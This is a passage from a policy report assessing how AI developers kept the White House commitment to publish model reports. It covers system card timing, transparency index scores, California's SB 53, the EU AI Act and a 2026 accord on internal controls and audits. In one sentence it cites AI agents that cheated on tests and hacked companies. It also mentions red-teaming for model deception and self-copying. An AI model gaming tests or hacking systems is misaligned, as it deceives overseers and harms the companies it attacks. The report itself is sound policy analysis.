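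In each of these four cases, either the developer eventually published a report or the model was not clearly in scope, but the delays were avoidable. OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini on their launch day, 16 April 2025, two days after it released GPT-4.1 without one. Anthropic also published a system card on launch day for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that May, as did OpenAI for GPT-5 in August.

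These cases come from two companies whose launches journalists follow closely, so they don't show how often other signatories, such as Salesforce or Adobe, released a model without a report.

### What the companies say about themselves

The companies' own accounts are more favourable than the release record, and mostly less specific. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since signing. In *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson said the administration was grateful for the companies' progress. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley thought that, without federal legislation, the best the United States could do was demand that the companies keep their commitments.

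Transformer asked outsiders the same question that summer. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, thought most of them technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained that the public did not know what the companies' red-teaming was testing for or what it had found. Wang and colleagues later found the same weakness when they scored adversarial testing. Meta, for example, gave Transformer two facts that a customer would reasonably expect to find in a public report. A spokesperson said the company did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, but did assess their ability to carry out cyber operations autonomously.

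In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked each signatory to list its specific actions under each numbered commitment, with links to public evidence, for a report planned for February 2025. Amazon answered on 28 January 2025, after the deadline, and did not go through the commitments by number. Schrantz (2025) described Amazon's red-teaming, its work with outside researchers and its invisible watermarks for generated images and video. She did not mention the technical report or the service cards for Nova. Those documents earned Amazon six of the seven points for public reporting, the commitment it had kept best.

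Schrantz wrote in Amazon's letter that the company had tested Nova extensively in-house and had developed red-teaming methods with companies that specialise in CBRN risks and in deception by models. She gave no findings, which is consistent with Amazon's score on commitment six, where the only point it lost was for adversarial testing results. Google's reply of 17 January did follow the numbered list. Its answer on red-teaming described a $10 million fund for safety research, continuing tests of its frontier models and a new team that probes for harmful content, but gave no results from any of them.

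Anthropic keeps a standing page that tracks its voluntary commitments, which is more useful than an answer to a letter because anyone can check it at any time. Anthropic also claims to publish a card or addendum with each new model family, which addresses coverage, something the Stanford scores leave out. But commitment six applies to significant releases, and a company can release several significant models within one family. Like the other companies' accounts, Anthropic's page lists what the company has done, so a reader looking for a missing report has to compare the list with a separate record of releases.

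### Later outside assessments

The closest thing to a repeat of the study is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index on which Wang and colleagues modelled their rubric. It scored 13 companies, six of which had signed the White House commitments, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use.

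| Company | Commitment six, end of 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 86% | 95 |
| Anthropic | 100% | 46 |
| Google | 86% | 41 |
| Amazon | 86% | 39 |
| OpenAI | 71% | 35 |
| Meta | 71% | 31 |

Apart from IBM, the companies rank in the same order on both measures. This supports the 2025 scores only mildly, because there are few companies and Klyman and Bommasani worked on both projects. The numbers in the right-hand column are much lower mostly because the questions are harder. Wan and colleagues ask for the sources of training data, the energy used and the number of users, none of which the companies promised the White House they would publish. IBM's 95, the highest score in the index's history, is consistent with its good result on commitment six.

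The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. All five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the table declined: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29. Some of this may be due to the indicators, which the team rewrote for 2025. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose, so the new indicators don't explain the whole decline.

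Two of the index's indicators, on evaluating capabilities and risks, are stricter than Wang and colleagues'. To earn these points, a company must run the tests before release and publish the results at the same time as the model, so a late system card would not qualify. The index also lets companies clarify their practices during scoring, which the White House study did not.

The index provides mixed evidence on whether companies describe their products better than they report their tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but withhold details an outsider would need to rely on the results, such as the methods or how far the test questions overlap with the training data. No company disclosed that overlap adequately.

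This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the six companies in the table were already the better reporters in 2024. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, they earned 72% of the available points for risks and tests, while the other ten signatories earned 13%. Both groups did well at describing their products. The gap between describing products and reporting risks and tests was therefore widest among companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which the 2025 index did not score.

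In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers had published with their models. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 concrete results, and a 3 results with enough detail to interpret them. The reports averaged 0.77. Studies and leaderboards published after release, mostly by outsiders, averaged 2.64, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers found the later studies by searching for evaluations of these topics.

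Reuel and colleagues' grades for bias provide a check on the study's societal-risks indicator. Google averaged 2.0, Cohere 1.83, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47, Anthropic 1.22 and Stability AI 0. These grades fit five of the six results from Wang and colleagues, who gave the point to Google, Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic and withheld it from Stability AI. They also gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a zero, despite Meta's good average. Reuel and colleagues trace that average to older models, up to Llama 2, and found only vague mentions of bias in Meta's latest release, which supports the zero.

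The grades also show that a company can earn a point for reporting very little. Anthropic scored 100% on commitment six, but its bias grade of 1.22 is closer to "vague mention" than to "concrete results". Its average across all seven topics was 0.51, below that of Cohere, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Several of those topics, such as the pay of content moderators, go beyond the White House text, so the bias grade is the fairer comparison.

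Reuel and colleagues report that coverage of bias has declined over time, but their quarterly averages are erratic, falling from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rising to 1.09 in the third. Their ten interviews with model developers are more telling. One developer at a for-profit company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and blamed the political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". These remarks directly support the commercial explanation of why companies report uses more readily than risks.

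Two papers from 2026 found the same weakness in other kinds of model. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audited how the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators covered child sexual abuse. Among those that had a model card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards of models that anyone can download. Their safety sections often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how the developer tested it or how it failed. By keyword count, Meta's and Google's cards used more safety vocabulary than most, but the count does not separate test results from disclaimers.

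Together, the later assessments confirm that companies report on their tests less well than they describe their products. By 2025, the largest developers more often published sparse test results than omitted them.

### Laws that now require reports

For some of the signatories, part of commitment six is now a legal duty. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek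 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This fixes the most obvious flaw in the commitment, the missing deadline. A large developer that published its report three weeks after launch would now be breaking the law. Developers can still partly rely on the "experimental" defence, because the Act does not count sharing a model as deployment if it is done mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate the model. But that would be hard to argue about a model in a free consumer app.

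In other respects SB 53 is narrower than commitment six. It does not require a company to report benchmark results, ordinary performance limitations, or effects on fairness and bias. Its computing threshold also excludes many smaller models, probably including most of those from Salesforce, Adobe and IBM. Other states have followed California. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws cite, as a warning, AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies.

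The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It requires more documentation than SB 53 but less publication. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators, including details of testing, and must explain a model's capabilities and limitations to businesses that build on it. The main document they have to publish is a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also carry out adversarial testing and report the results to regulators, but they don't have to publish them. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

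Under the White House text, the commitments lapse only when law covers "substantially the same issues", and neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules clearly do that. SB 53 leaves out fairness and limitations, and the EU's rules leave out most public reporting. A company could argue that the two together come close enough, at least for its largest models, but nobody has the job of deciding whether it is right. A federal law could settle the matter, but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposed federal legislation in September 2026 and that Congress was at an impasse.

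### The Joint Commitment of 2026

Instead of a law, the Trump administration obtained a new promise. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All but xAI had signed the earlier commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

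- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the findings and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

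Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, targeted at companies according to their place in the AI supply chain, and publicly verifiable. The Joint Commitment follows the recommendation on targeting most closely. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and its six signatories are much more alike than the earlier sixteen, which ranged from OpenAI to Palantir. Nvidia differs from the other five because it is mainly a chipmaker, but it also develops models.

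The promise is only partly precise. The text as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls for "robust" controls without defining "robust", and it gives no dates. The White House set deadlines on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These dates make the promise easier to test than commitment six, but the companies write the minimum standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

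The Joint Commitment falls furthest short on public verification. None of its four layers requires a company to publish a report on a model, and the auditor's findings go to the board. The signatories state that the controls and audits will give the public confidence in the technology, but the public would have to take the companies' word for what the audits found. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the industry's leaders would provide "oversight and transparency" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord arranges for oversight but contains almost nothing on transparency.

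The accord still goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an outside auditor could discover that a company's tests were poor or that its controls had failed, which no reader of a system card can do. Publishing a summary of each audit would add the openness of commitment six. The accord does not currently replace the older promise, since it does not cover the same things and is not a regulation. The December timetable requires the companies to announce only the roadmap. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the roadmap concerns how they will put internal controls in place, so a company could meet that deadline without publishing any test results.
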